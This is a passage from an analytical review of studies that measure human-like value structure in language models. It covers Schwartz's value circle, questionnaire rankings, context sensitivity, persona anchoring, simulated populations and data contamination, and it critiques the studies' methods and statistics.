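Experiments can rule out many of these explanations because the researcher chooses which value to change. Maio, Pakizeh and two colleagues did this in work published in 2009. According to Bardi and colleagues, changing one value moved others in the same higher-order group in the same direction, on average, and those in the opposite group the other way. A shared life event can't explain that result, so it is the best evidence that values affect one another within a person.

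The experiment doesn't establish that people's values changed in a lasting way. People who have just thought hard about one value may rate the others lower or higher by comparison, without any lasting change in what they care about. Daniel and colleagues note that value changes can be short-lived and reversible. The experiment also measured only the four higher-order values, so it can't show whether the effect weakens step by step around the circle. Researchers have since run a similar test on language models by pushing a model toward one value and measuring the rest.

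### Trade-offs and behavior

If people act on trade-offs between values, the gap between two opposing values should predict behavior better than either value alone. Schwartz published a laboratory study in 1996 that supports this, using a social dilemma, a game in which each player does better by holding back but everyone does better if all contribute. According to Bardi and colleagues, whether players contributed depended both on how much they valued benevolence and on how important it was to them compared with power.

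Surveys give weaker support. Among the 54,673 European adults whose answers Borg and Bardi analyzed, attending religious services correlated at 0.27 with valuing tradition and at −0.14 with valuing hedonism, so these opposing values had opposite relations to the same behavior. But if only a value's importance relative to a person's other values mattered, centered scores, which measure this, should predict attendance better than raw ones. For tradition, the correlation was almost the same after centering, at 0.26. The raw correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in attendance. Neither Schwartz's game nor the survey changed anyone's values, so both show only association. Valuing tradition could lead people to attend services, but attending could just as easily lead them to value tradition more.

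Maio and colleagues also tested the effect on behavior in experiments that used priming, which means bringing a value to mind without asking anyone to adopt it. Priming achievement made participants do better at puzzles and help the experimenter less, and priming benevolence had the reverse effect. This is causal evidence that activating one value can suppress behavior that expresses its opposite. However, many priming effects from that period of social psychology failed to replicate, and a brief reminder changes what a person is thinking about more than their lasting priorities. The results are also group averages, so an individual like the helicopter pilot could respond differently.

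## Asking models directly: value questionnaires without an assigned value

The simplest way to study a model's values is to give it a questionnaire written for people without telling it what kind of person to be. Researchers have learned a lot this way about which values models rate highly, but much less about how those values are related.

### The first rankings

In *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) gave a personality test and a values questionnaire to GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. When they gave the model a memory of its earlier answers, its value scores resembled those of human samples. Such a memory lets a model compare each portrait with those it has already rated, as a person would, but the model can also just repeat its earlier pattern of answers.

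*What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) used free text instead. Researchers prompted ChatGPT with the names of Schwartz's values and counted the words in its replies that belonged to each of the ten broad values. For every prompt, words for the named value were the most common. Replies about tradition contained 208 words for tradition, 16 for stimulation and five for hedonism. Replies about conformity contained 372 words for conformity, 172 for universalism and only 19 for tradition, although tradition is much closer to conformity on the circle than universalism is. This is good evidence that ChatGPT could tell the values apart, but not that it held them, since a person can describe tradition accurately without caring about it.

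For *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024), Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR ten times each to Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023. They compared the scores with the medians from Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 cultural groups. All four models rated universalism higher than the human medians, and achievement, face and power lower. All except GPT-3.5 also rated self-direction higher. The models differed from one another on benevolence and conformity.

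The prompt makes these scores hard to interpret. The researchers told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style and asked how well each portrait matched the style the creators wanted. A model could answer correctly by describing its company's intentions, even if it tended to behave differently.

The researchers also gave the models two dilemmas from mental health care, one setting universalism against power and the other self-direction against tradition. All four models chose universalism and self-direction in all ten runs, which Hadar-Shoval and colleagues take as evidence that the value scores predict choices. The choices fit the general ranking, but because every model chose the same options, the dilemmas can't show whether a model that scores higher on a value is more likely to act on it. GPT-3.5, the only model that didn't rate self-direction higher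 than people do, chose it as reliably as the others.

### Why forty runs are not forty people

Rankings like these can't show how a model's values are related to one another. Measuring those relationships requires respondents who differ, and repeated runs of one model may differ only through random sampling. Rozen and colleagues included a condition without a persona, but only alongside prompts designed to produce more varied respondents.

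Hadar-Shoval and colleagues got around the problem by pooling all 40 runs and correlating the ten values across them. They describe the result as similar to Schwartz's model. Some of the correlations do fit it well:

- hedonism and stimulation, which are neighbors, correlate at 0.78
- conformity and tradition, also neighbors, correlate at 0.62
- conformity and hedonism, which are on opposite sides, correlate at −0.61

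Other correlations contradict the expected structure of human values. Security and conformity are neighbors in that structure but correlate at −0.46, and self-direction and stimulation, which make up openness to change, correlate at −0.47. Benevolence and achievement should conflict but correlate at 0.26.

The published correlations average 0.11 for neighboring values on the circle, −0.11, −0.07 and −0.15 for values two, three and four steps apart, and −0.31 for opposites. This is roughly the predicted decline, though it is uneven.

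However, the 40 runs come from only four models with clearly different profiles, so the correlations probably reflect differences between models more than variation within any one model. In the extreme case, if each model's ten runs were identical, the correlations would be based on only four data points. With four data points, two unrelated, normally distributed values show a correlation beyond ±0.5 half the time. The study's significance tests treat the 40 runs as independent and so overstate the reliability of the correlations.

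The same problem affects the questionnaire's apparent reliability. All ten values had a Cronbach's alpha above 0.70, which is higher than is usual in human samples. But if one company's model rates all the security items high and another's rates them all low, alpha will be high even if the items don't vary together within either model.

### Answers that shift with irrelevant context

Values are supposed to hold across situations, so a chat about chess shouldn't change them. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, tested this on a version of GPT-3.5. They gave it a portrait questionnaire after changing the context in one of three ways:

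- The model first had a short conversation about chess, history, poetry, grammar or a joke.
- The questions appeared as ordinary chat or inside a configuration file, Python code, C++ code or LaTeX, a typesetting language.
- The model first received the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a type of music, such as jazz, gospel or heavy metal.

The conversations and the text formats significantly changed the scores for all ten values, and the music paragraphs changed all except power. For example, the model rated benevolence, universalism and self-direction lower when the questions appeared in C++ than in chat. Switching from jazz to gospel changed the stimulation score by a large amount.

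The experiment also shows that the order of the answer options affects the scores. The researchers repeated each questionnaire 50 times with the options shuffled, and always took the model's most probable answer. This removes random sampling, so the spread of scores within one context must come almost entirely from the shuffling. This order effect is evidence against the stability of the model's answers.

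Kovač and colleagues argue from such results that researchers should stop treating a language model as an individual and think of it instead as a "superposition of perspectives", meaning that it can write from many points of view and each prompt brings out one of them. This explains why the scores change, but it may go too far as a general description, because scores can change a lot while their order stays the same.

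Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, measured that order directly in 21 models. They gave each model, with no persona, the 40-item portrait questionnaire after conversations on the same five topics. They then correlated the order of the model's ten values between topics. A correlation of 1 means the order never changed.

| Respondent | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.84 |
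| Qwen-72B | 0.73 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.2 | 0.48 |
| Llama-2-70B, chat version | 0.47 |
| Llama-2-70B, before chat training | 0.17 |
| People, from age 10 to 12 | 0.66 |
| People, from age 20 to 28 | 0.59 |

Every model given further training to follow instructions or hold conversations was more stable than the version without it. Longer conversations made no difference to the most stable models. The human figures come from studies that followed people for years, and a person's priorities should change much less after a joke than between the ages of 20 and 28, so the comparison makes the models look better than they should. As the researchers point out, it can show that Llama-2 is less stable than people, but not that Mixtral is as stable as people.

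These are old models, and newer ones differ widely in how consistently they answer, even when the prompt stays the same. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten recent models each survey question 20 times with identical wording. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77 percent of the questions, GPT-5.5 on 54 percent and DeepSeek V4 on 15 percent. On average, about one in 20 of Opus 4.6's answers differed from its usual answer to the question, compared with five in 20 for DeepSeek V4.

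Wording also matters. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* had GPT-5.1 rank 140 moral statements, then repeated the task with paraphrased instructions. The average rankings under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at a temperature of 0, and at 0.30 at a temperature of 0.7. Each average covered just three runs, and even two runs with identical instructions correlate at only about 0.48. With that much noise, two averages of three runs should still correlate at roughly 0.7, so the paraphrase changed the ranking by much more than chance would. This was one model on an unusually long task, and the effect may be smaller on a 57-item questionnaire, but it is enough to make any ranking from a single prompt suspect.

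### Sorting 140 statements

The paraphrase test was a side check in a study designed to measure value structure. Respondents can rate everything as important, so the researchers used Q-sorting, in which respondents place statements in columns with a fixed number of spaces. The nine columns ran from −4 to +4, with eight spaces in each of the two outermost columns and 28 in the middle one. The statements covered all parts of Schwartz's circle.

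Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted the statements by hand. Twelve models ranked the statements from first to last, and a program divided each ranking into the same nine columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures, producing 240 model sorts.

The researchers then grouped people whose sorts were similar and calculated a typical sort for each group. They found three:

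- *Empathic Protection*, which 22 people's sorts defined
- *Civic Decency*, which eight people's sorts defined
- *Liberty and Accountability*, which five people's sorts defined

Leaving out any one person barely changed these three viewpoints. Each statement's position in each of the three typical sorts gave one of its coordinates on a three-dimensional human map.

For each model, the researchers built a map from the differences between its ten runs and compared it with the human map in two ways. The first number is the correlation between the maps' coordinates after Procrustes analysis, and the second is the correlation between the distances on the two maps. The table gives both numbers at a temperature of 0, along with how strongly each model's runs correlated with one another.

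| Model | Agreement between runs | Match of coordinates | Match of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.00 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.76 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
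| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 1.00 | none | none |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | none | none |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | none | none |

These scores are low, especially since even unrelated maps usually get a coordinate score somewhat above zero. The distance scores aren't inflated in this way, and most of them are close to zero. Raising the temperature to 0.7 improved some models' scores and lowered others, but no score exceeded 0.37.

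The researchers also compared the maps separately within openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The same model could match the human map moderately in one region and not at all, or negatively, in another. They warn that a favorable overall score can hide such local distortions. The warning is sensible, although no model in this study scored high enough overall for it to matter much here.

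The two maps measure different things, so the mismatch between them doesn't show that the models' values lack human-like structure. The human map reflects how people with different outlooks rank the statements, while a model's map reflects how its ranking changes from one run to the next. Suppose one person sorted the statements on ten different days. The sorts would differ mainly where she was undecided, for instance between two statements about fairness that seem equally important to her. A map of those differences would show what she was undecided about, and there is no reason to expect it to resemble a map of how she differs from other people.

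The calculations differ as well. A statement that all three human groups put in the top column gets a high position on all three human dimensions. But if a model puts a statement first in every run, the statement's rank doesn't vary, so the usual form of principal component analysis, the method used for the models, places it at zero. Even a model with firm priorities that match human ones could therefore score badly.

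The table suggests this is a real problem. Agreement between runs correlates at −0.82 with the match of coordinates, both across the nine models with a score and across the ten with a score at a temperature of 0.7. Models that changed their rankings more tended to score as more human-like. The score may therefore partly measure how much a model varies, since a map built from a few small changes is mostly noise.

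No map can be drawn for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, because they put the 140 statements in the same order every time, even at a temperature of 0.7. The models may have steady moral priorities, or they may have followed some simple rule, such as staying close to the order in which they received the statements. The researchers rightly treat these cases as impossible to score rather than as very good or very bad.

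They also report a simpler comparison that doesn't depend on differences between runs. For each model and temperature, they correlated the average ranking with each of the three human viewpoints and kept the highest correlation. The median of these was 0.14 and the maximum was 0.33. This is better evidence that the models ranked these statements differently from the 35 people, but it doesn't show how the models' values are related.

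### Models among survey respondents

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared models with a much larger human sample. They used 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey about religion, politics, the economy and society, which about 95,000 people had answered. They decided which of Schwartz's ten values each question counted for or against, then converted every respondent's answers into a score for each value.

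They then asked 106 models the same questions in 625 contexts, which combined five levels of each of four pressures: economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. Each model's 625 sets of scores formed a cloud that could be compared with the cloud of people's scores.

Most models were farther from even their closest country than the two most distant countries were from each other, a distance of 0.48. Differences in average scores accounted for about 92 percent of the gap, measured in squared distance. About half of a selection of leading models also varied less in their answers than the people of any single country. Zhang and colleagues call this "value crystallization" and attribute it to training that rewards a narrow set of socially approved answers.

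The finding that models differ from people on average is plausible, but the ten scores may not measure Schwartz's values very well. By the researchers' key, the average person's top three values are universalism, power and conformity, but on the PVQ-RR, the two power values come last in the pooled ranking of 49 cultural groups. The key's power score therefore probably measures something else, such as deference to strong leaders or views about the economy.

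The researchers sorted the survey respondents into five types and found that nine of 12 closed-source models were closest to the "Dynamic Challenger", a type that makes up 10.5 percent of people and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Yet power isn't among the top three values of any of those 12 models. If a model is far from all five types, even the nearest one can describe it poorly.

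The compact clouds are weak evidence that models' values vary less than people's. As in the Q-sort study, the human variation comes from different people and the model variation comes from different prompts. The survey respondents differ in age, religion, upbringing and much else, while the prompts varied only four kinds of pressure. A wider range of prompts could have produced a wider cloud.

Power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most in response to the contexts, while universalism and benevolence barely shifted. These results can't show whether the models' values are organized like people's, because the formula for sensitivity uses only the size of each shift and ignores its direction. If the values were organized that way, a context that lowered stimulation should have raised its opposites, such as tradition and conformity. Reasoning step by step before answering made models about 12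 percent less sensitive to context overall, but more sensitive to the prompts about risk.

Wightman and colleagues, at Ghent University, avoided the problem of translating questions into values by comparing the answers themselves. They used 47 questions from the European Social Survey, including the 21 portrait items, and the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries. For each model, they took the most common of its 20 answers to a question and compared it with each person's answer:

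agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

The averages over the questions that all ten models answered ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. Mistral Large had the second-highest average, at 0.71.

These two leaders also tended to choose the middle of the scale, which raises a model's score under this formula. If people's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a model that always answers 5 scores 0.75, and one that always answers 10 scores 0.55. A model with no opinions can appear closer to people than one with strong opinions that many people share. Refusals also complicate the ranking. Opus 4.7 declined to answer about 21 percent of the time, and the main comparison left out eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions.

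The differences between groups of people are more informative than the differences between models. On average, the models agreed more with people who had more education, higher incomes and less religious commitment. They agreed most with people in Sweden and least with people in Bulgaria, a difference of 0.09. Giving every country the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics barely changed the differences between countries. Differences in how extreme each group's answers were didn't explain the main patterns.

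How much a person's country mattered depended on the questions. On the full set, country alone accounted for between 7 and 28 percent of the differences in how well people agreed with a given model. On the 21 portrait items, it accounted for much less for most models, with Claude Opus 4.6 the clearest exception. Most of the other questions concern specific issues that national politics strongly influences, such as adoption by gay couples or trust in the European Parliament. Someone who reports that a model "has Swedish values" may therefore be describing its political opinions more than its broad goals.

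Agreement on individual answers also can't show whether a model preserves the trade-offs between values. Suppose a person rates a tradition item 5 and a stimulation item 2. One model answers 6 and 3, and another answers 4 and 3. Both are one point off on each item, so they get the same score. But the first model preserves the person's three-point preference for tradition, while the second reduces it to one point.

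## Giving the model a persona: does the human pattern appear?

Repeated runs of one prompt differ mostly by chance, so researchers who want more varied respondents give the model different personas. If the personas differ in the way people do, their answers should arrange the 19 values in Schwartz's circle.

Rozen and colleagues studied this in a paper for ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They tested six models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and two sizes each of the open models Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. In each run, the model received all 57 items of the PVQ-RR in one session and replied only with ratings. Each model completed 300 runs with each of five prompts at a temperature of 0, and the same number at 0.7, for a total of 3,000 runs per model.

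### Five prompts

- *Basic*: the model only receives the instruction to rate how much each person described "is like you".
- *Names*: the model answers as someone with a title and surname, such as Ms. Nguyen or Mr. Duffy. The surnames come from five ethnic groups.
- *Demographic*: the model answers as a person with a random age, gender, type of work and hobby.
- *Generated persona*: the model first invents a character in two or three sentences, then answers as that character. One was Emily, a marketing manager of 25 who loves her career and enjoys being with friends and family.
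- *Value anchor*: the model answers "as a person that is", followed by a phrase for one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

The anchor phrases come from a different questionnaire, so the prompt doesn't contain the exact items the model is about to rate. But the wording is still close. For example, the anchor phrase "Obeying all rules and laws" is nearly the same as the PVQ-RR item "Obeying all the laws is important to her".

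The anchored personas are also less varied than the number of runs suggests. The list has 20 phrases, one for each value and one for animal welfare, so if the researchers spread the 300 runs evenly, each phrase accounts for 15. At a temperature of 0, those 15 runs should be nearly identical, apart from any difference between the male and female versions of the questionnaire. The 300 runs then amount to 20 to 40 different respondents.

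### Rankings

With most prompts, the models ranked the values much as people in the 49 cultural groups do. Many rank correlations were above 0.8, and those with value anchors ranged from 0.75 to 0.85.

The clear exception was GPT-4 with the basic prompt. It ranked obeying rules first and caring for close friends and family 18th, while people ranked them 16th and first. Rozen and colleagues think such answers reflect artifacts of the training data. Another possibility is that GPT-4 answered as an AI system, which has rules to follow and no friends or family. In that case the answers were sensible, but they described a kind of respondent the questionnaire wasn't designed for.

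Even a surname was enough to remove this oddity. When GPT-4 answered as Ms. Nguyen or Mr. Duffy at a temperature of 0, caring tied for first with four other values, and all five had an average centered score of 0.66. GPT-4 probably gave these five values almost the same rating whatever the name was. A human-like ranking can therefore come from personas that hardly differ.

The anchored personas kept some of the models' usual leanings. On average, all six models rated caring for nature higher and dominance lower than people do. GPT-4's average for nature was 0.98 at a temperature of 0, compared with about −0.1 for people, and its average for dominance was −2.14, compared with −1.40.

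### The circle

Rozen and colleagues drew a map of the 19 values for each model and prompt, then used Procrustes analysis to compare it with the human map. The table gives the remaining mismatch at a temperature of 0 and then at 0.7, where a lower number means a closer match.

| Model | Basic | Names | Demographic | Generated persona | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.32, 0.28 | 0.53, 0.74 | 0.25, 0.22 | 0.23, 0.22 |
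| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87, 0.69 | 0.71, 0.57 | 0.42, 0.75 | 0.39, 0.28 | 0.11, 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80, 0.57 | 0.60, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.47 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.18, 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61, 0.44 | 0.45, 0.44 | 0.29, 0.22 | 0.37, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42, 0.82 | 0.23, 0.12 | 0.19, 0.16 | 0.39, 0.32 | 0.10, 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none, 0.64 | 0.23, 0.19 | none, 0.15 | 0.31, 0.25 | 0.16, 0.17 |

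Randomly shuffling the labels on an evenly spaced circle of 19 values gives an average mismatch of about 0.92, so GPT-4's map with the basic prompt was no more human-like than a random arrangement. Results with the basic prompt were also erratic. Gemma 2 9B's mismatch went from 0.42 to 0.82 when the temperature changed, probably because its runs at a temperature of 0 contained very few different answers.

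With value anchors, the mismatch was between 0.10 and 0.23 for every model, compared with 0.42 to 0.92 for the basic prompt. Anchoring had the lowest mismatch in ten of the 12 combinations of model and temperature, so Rozen and colleagues' statement that it "consistently" gives the closest match is almost true. In the two exceptions, both at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4 did equally well with characters it had invented, and Gemma 2 27B did slightly better with demographic personas. Names also came close to anchors for Gemma 2 9B at that temperature, with a mismatch of 0.12 compared with 0.11.

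These exceptions are informative because the prompts didn't name any value. If a set of personas differed in only one way, for instance from young and adventurous to old and cautious, the values would fall roughly along a line, and the mismatch could not drop far below 0.5. Gemma's demographic personas scored between 0.15 and 0.19, so they must have differed in at least two ways. Several of the Llama and Gemini scores are about what we would expect if the personas differed in only one way.

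A model that sees all 57 items at once could adjust each rating to fit the others. To check whether this mattered, Rozen and colleagues gave the two Llama models the items one at a time. Anchoring still did best, with a mismatch of 0.18 for the smaller model and 0.14 for the larger. For three of the four prompts, the published scores for this check are the same at both temperatures, which may be an error in the table.

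### Why anchoring produces a circle

The researchers also looked at how anchoring one value affects the others. They arranged each anchored profile in the order of the circle, shifted it so that the anchored value came first, and averaged the profiles. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbors slightly lower, and values on the far side of the circle lowest. For every model except Gemma 2 9B, the average followed a sine wave.

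This wave is enough to produce Schwartz's circle. Suppose two values lie at angles θ₁ and θ₂ on the circle, and the anchor lies at angle α. If scores fall off as the cosine of the distance from the anchor, the two values' scores are:

x₁ = m₁ + A · cos(θ₁ − α)

x₂ = m₂ + A · cos(θ₂ − α)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the model's usual scores for the two values, and A is the strength of the anchor's effect. If the anchors are evenly spaced around the circle, the cosines average to zero, so each value's average over all anchors is simply m₁ or m₂. The variance of each score is A² times the average of a squared cosine, which is A²/2. The covariance is the average product of the two scores' distances from their averages:

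cov = A² · average of cos(θ₁ − α) · cos(θ₂ − α)

A standard identity turns the product of two cosines into a sum:

cov = (A²/2) · average of [cos(θ₁ − θ₂) + cos(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2α)]

The second cosine averages to zero over the anchors, and the first doesn't depend on the anchor at all. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

r = cos(θ₁ − θ₂)

This is exactly the ideal circle. For example, if four personas are anchored on the four higher-order values, with m = 4 and A = 1, the persona anchored on openness to change rates openness 5, conservation 3 and the other two values 4. Across the four personas, openness and conservation correlate at −1, and neighboring values correlate at 0.

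The circle therefore comes partly from the model and partly from the researchers' choice of evenly spread anchors. To produce the wave, the model must have learned which values people tend to combine. The even spread guarantees that some personas prize each value and others prize its opposite. A names prompt doesn't guarantee this, so a model could have learned just as much about values and still produce a poor map.

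If scores fall steadily on both sides of the anchor, the correlations also fall steadily with distance, and the map has the values in the right order even when the scores don't form a perfect wave. That may be why Gemma 2 9B had one of the best maps without following the wave.

The correlation does not depend on the usual scores, m₁ and m₂, so anchored personas can form a human-like circle while keeping the model's usual ranking.

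### Does a circle mean a coherent persona?

Rozen and colleagues think the human pattern does appear. They point out that the prompt mentions only one value, so the model has to fill in the rest. In their view, the instruction guides all of a model's answers, and models can produce a "population" of individuals, each with distinct but coherent priorities. They also suggest that models implicitly understand how human values are structured.

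The claim about understanding is well supported, because a model that raised only its rating of the named value would not have produced a circle. When a persona anchored on tradition also rates rule-following higher and excitement lower, its answers change as the theory predicts for a person who comes to care more about tradition.

The claim about coherent individuals goes further than the evidence. Rozen and colleagues tested their personas only on the questionnaire, so they can't show whether a persona keeps its priorities when the conversation moves on to advice or a decision. A novelist could answer the questionnaire as a devout villager would, then as a racing driver would, and with enough characters the answers would form a circle. This would show that the novelist understands people, but not that the novelist holds any of these values or that the villager would act in character in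 the next chapter.

A circle can appear even when personas fail to adopt the value they are supposed to prize, because the correlations don't depend on each value's average score. GPT-4's anchored personas gave dominance an average score of −2.14 and caring 1.18. Suppose the anchor's effect, A, is 1 and the two values are exactly opposite. A persona anchored on dominance would then score −1.14 on dominance and 0.18 on caring. The model would still rate caring well above dominance while playing someone who wants authority over others, yet the map would show a perfect circle. The averaged wave can't rule this out, because averaging over all anchors also removes the differences between the values' average scores. To check whether personas adopt their assigned values, researchers would have to report how often each persona ranks its own anchor first.

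Anchored personas also leave out people who combine opposing values, such as the helicopter pilot who prizes both excitement and rules. Each prompt names only one value, so each persona has one peak. Researchers could test this by naming two opposing values in the same prompt. Both should score high if the model can play someone like the pilot, but probably only one will if the model has just learned a set of types.

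Personas without an assigned value provide better evidence of coherence, because nobody chose their places on the circle. GPT-4's invented characters and Gemma's demographic personas did well on this test. But a description like Emily's, which mentions her career, friends and family, nearly names achievement and benevolence. Surnames and ages can also bring in stereotypes. Because the score rescales the maps, tiny differences between personas count as much as large ones. The results also depend heavily on the model. At a temperature of 0.7, the same surnames gave a mismatch of 0.12 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.57 for Gemini.

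### Simulating a whole population

In May 2026, Yehudai and colleagues extended the idea to seven models, including Llama 3 70B, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, and tested behavior as well as values. They asked more than five million questions. Their prompts described each of the ten broad values in a sentence or two. For power, they told the model to imagine being a person who greatly values power, and mentioned status, prestige and control over people and resources.

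The models first had to agree or disagree with statements about politics, ethics, personality and other subjects. Models given conservation and self-enhancement prompts agreed more with conservative political statements than models given openness and self-transcendence prompts, as in studies of people. Across all subjects, prompts for opposing higher-order values produced negatively correlated patterns of agreement. This structure was weaker and less consistent when the prompt named the value without describing it. The descriptions therefore contribute to the effect, and they contain much of the theory. The one for universalism, for instance, mentions tolerance, equality, social justice and protecting the environment.

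For the circle, the models answered the 40-item portrait questionnaire 100 times with each prompt. Yehudai and colleagues then combined the answers into simulated populations in five ways:

| Population | Who is in it | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Equal numbers for each of the ten values | 79.4 |
| Normalized | Only people with a dominant value, in human proportions | 80.9 |
| Even | Human proportions, with everyone else spread equally over the ten values | 81.8 |
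| No priming | Human proportions, with the model's answers without a value prompt standing in for everyone else | 82.8 |
| Model-specific | More weight on prompts that produce a more human-like structure | 78.8 |

These scores are one minus the disparity, multiplied by 100. Individual scores ranged from 71.1 to 88.4, whereas shuffling the labels of ten evenly spaced values gives about 17. The anchored maps in the earlier study would score between 77 and 90 on this scale if their mismatch is the usual disparity. It appears to be, because the correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 that Rozen and colleagues report for anchoring are almost exactly the square root of one minus the mismatch. Larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 77.2 over the five populations, while the older and smaller Mixtral 8x7B averaged 86.7.

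The human proportions come from Witte and colleagues, who found that up to 53 percent of people have no dominant value. Using them adds information from outside the model, so a higher score for these populations doesn't mean that the model itself contains more information about values. The best population scored only 3.4 points higher on average than the uniform one, which uses no human proportions, so the structure has to come from the model. The small gain fits the cosine derivation, in which an even spread of prompts is enough to produce a circle.

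Despite its name, the model-specific population also depends on human data, because Yehudai and colleagues chose its weights by comparing each prompt's correlations with the human ones. It still scored slightly lower than the uniform population. One likely reason is that repeated answers to a single value prompt differ mainly through random sampling, so their correlations are a poor measure of how well the model captures that value.

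Yehudai and colleagues propose these populations as a cheap way to try out psychological studies, and they make no claim about the models' internal psychology. The evidence supports this goal better than the more ambitious one of showing that a model has coherent values.

### From values to reported behavior

The same study compared how values relate to behavior in models and in people. The models answered the values questionnaire and five behavior questionnaires separately, with the same value prompts. For each behavior questionnaire, the researchers calculated how strongly each value correlated with each behavior, then compared these correlations with the human ones by correlating the two sets. The table shows the results for the population that includes the model without a value prompt.

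| Questionnaire | Average agreement with people | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping money or giving it to a partner and a charity | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| Everyday behavior | 0.73 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| Big Five personality traits | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| Choosing causes to donate to | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.50 |
| Helping and sharing | 0.39 | −0.04 to 0.60 |

Because the models answered the questionnaires separately, they couldn't copy their earlier ratings. The agreement is good evidence that they know what people with certain values tend to do. It's weaker evidence that the models' own values guide what they do, since the prompt assigned the values and the personas only reported their behavior or said what they would choose. A model told that it greatly values benevolence doesn't need stable priorities to say that it often helps others.

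The human benchmarks also differ in quality. The benchmark for the money game, where agreement was highest, comes from only 46 Israeli business students, so a correlation can easily be off by 0.15 in either direction. The everyday behavior questionnaire has a different problem, which is that its 85 behaviors belong to groups that match Schwartz's values, so a model can often guess the relevant value from a behavior's description.

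In a better test of understanding, the model received a completed values questionnaire instead of a value description. It had to work out the person's priorities from the ratings and answer the behavior questions accordingly. Average agreement with people fell from 0.59 to 0.42, but results varied greatly between models. GPT-OSS-120B rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68, while Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17.

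Yehudai and colleagues conclude that stronger models use such indirect cues better. Qwen is a clear exception, since it had the highest agreement in the main analysis. Its result for the description alone was also higher there, at 0.68 instead of 0.56, and the researchers don't explain the difference. At least some models can use a whole profile of priorities, which is closer to playing a particular person than following a description of one value.

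### Have the models read the theory?

Schwartz's theory and questionnaires have been online for decades, so language models' training data almost certainly includes descriptions of them. A model could identify an item as a measure of tradition and answer it to fit the theory, which places tradition opposite stimulation. The circle would then come from psychology papers and be little evidence of what the model has learned from ordinary human writing.

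Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured how well 21 models know four psychological questionnaires, including the 40-item portrait questionnaire. Their average results for it were:

- When the researchers gave only the questionnaire's name and an item's number, the models' attempts to recite the item had an average similarity of 0.37 to the real text. Simply giving the definition of the value would have scored 0.41.
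- When the researchers hid the most important word in an item, the models guessed it 57 percent of the time.
- Asked which of the ten values an item measures, the models scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Asked to pick the answer that would produce a certain score, they missed by 0.35 points on average. Random answers would miss by 2.17.

Han and colleagues interpret this as strong contamination, meaning that the questionnaire was in the training data and affects the results. The last two tasks are weak evidence for that, because a person who had never seen the questionnaire could also match an item about caring for nature to universalism, or work out which answer gives a high score. Recitation is better evidence, but the models did poorly at it on average, though some newer ones did better. Across all four questionnaires, the similarity score was 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.46 for Claude Sonnet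 4.5, compared with 0.32 for the definitions.

Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.10, yet it had one of the lowest mismatches with the human circle in the anchoring study. Memory of the exact items is therefore unlikely to explain the circle, although the two studies used different versions of the questionnaire. Knowledge of the theory is harder to rule out, because a model could know the circle without remembering the items, and Han and colleagues didn't ask the models which values are neighbors or opposites.

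The weaker results with value names alone count somewhat against the idea that models just look up the theory. A model that did so should need only the word "universalism" to find the right place on the circle. But the name may have been too short a cue to make the model use what it had learned about the theory.

It is hard to tell whether a model is recalling Schwartz's theory or drawing on an understanding of people, because the theory is largely correct. A model that had read only novels and forum posts could learn that devout characters tend to respect authority, and would give the same answers as one that had read Schwartz. The clearest test would be to train a model on text without any psychology and then anchor it. Researchers could also describe an invented theory in which stimulation and tradition are neighbors, and see whether the model's personas follow it. If they did, the circular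 pattern in the personas' values would mainly show that models can follow a theory.

### Unfamiliar items and newer models

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) came closest to a test with unfamiliar items in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They rewrote the 40 portrait items to make the value behind each one less obvious. They also reworded a personality questionnaire in this way, changing "is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

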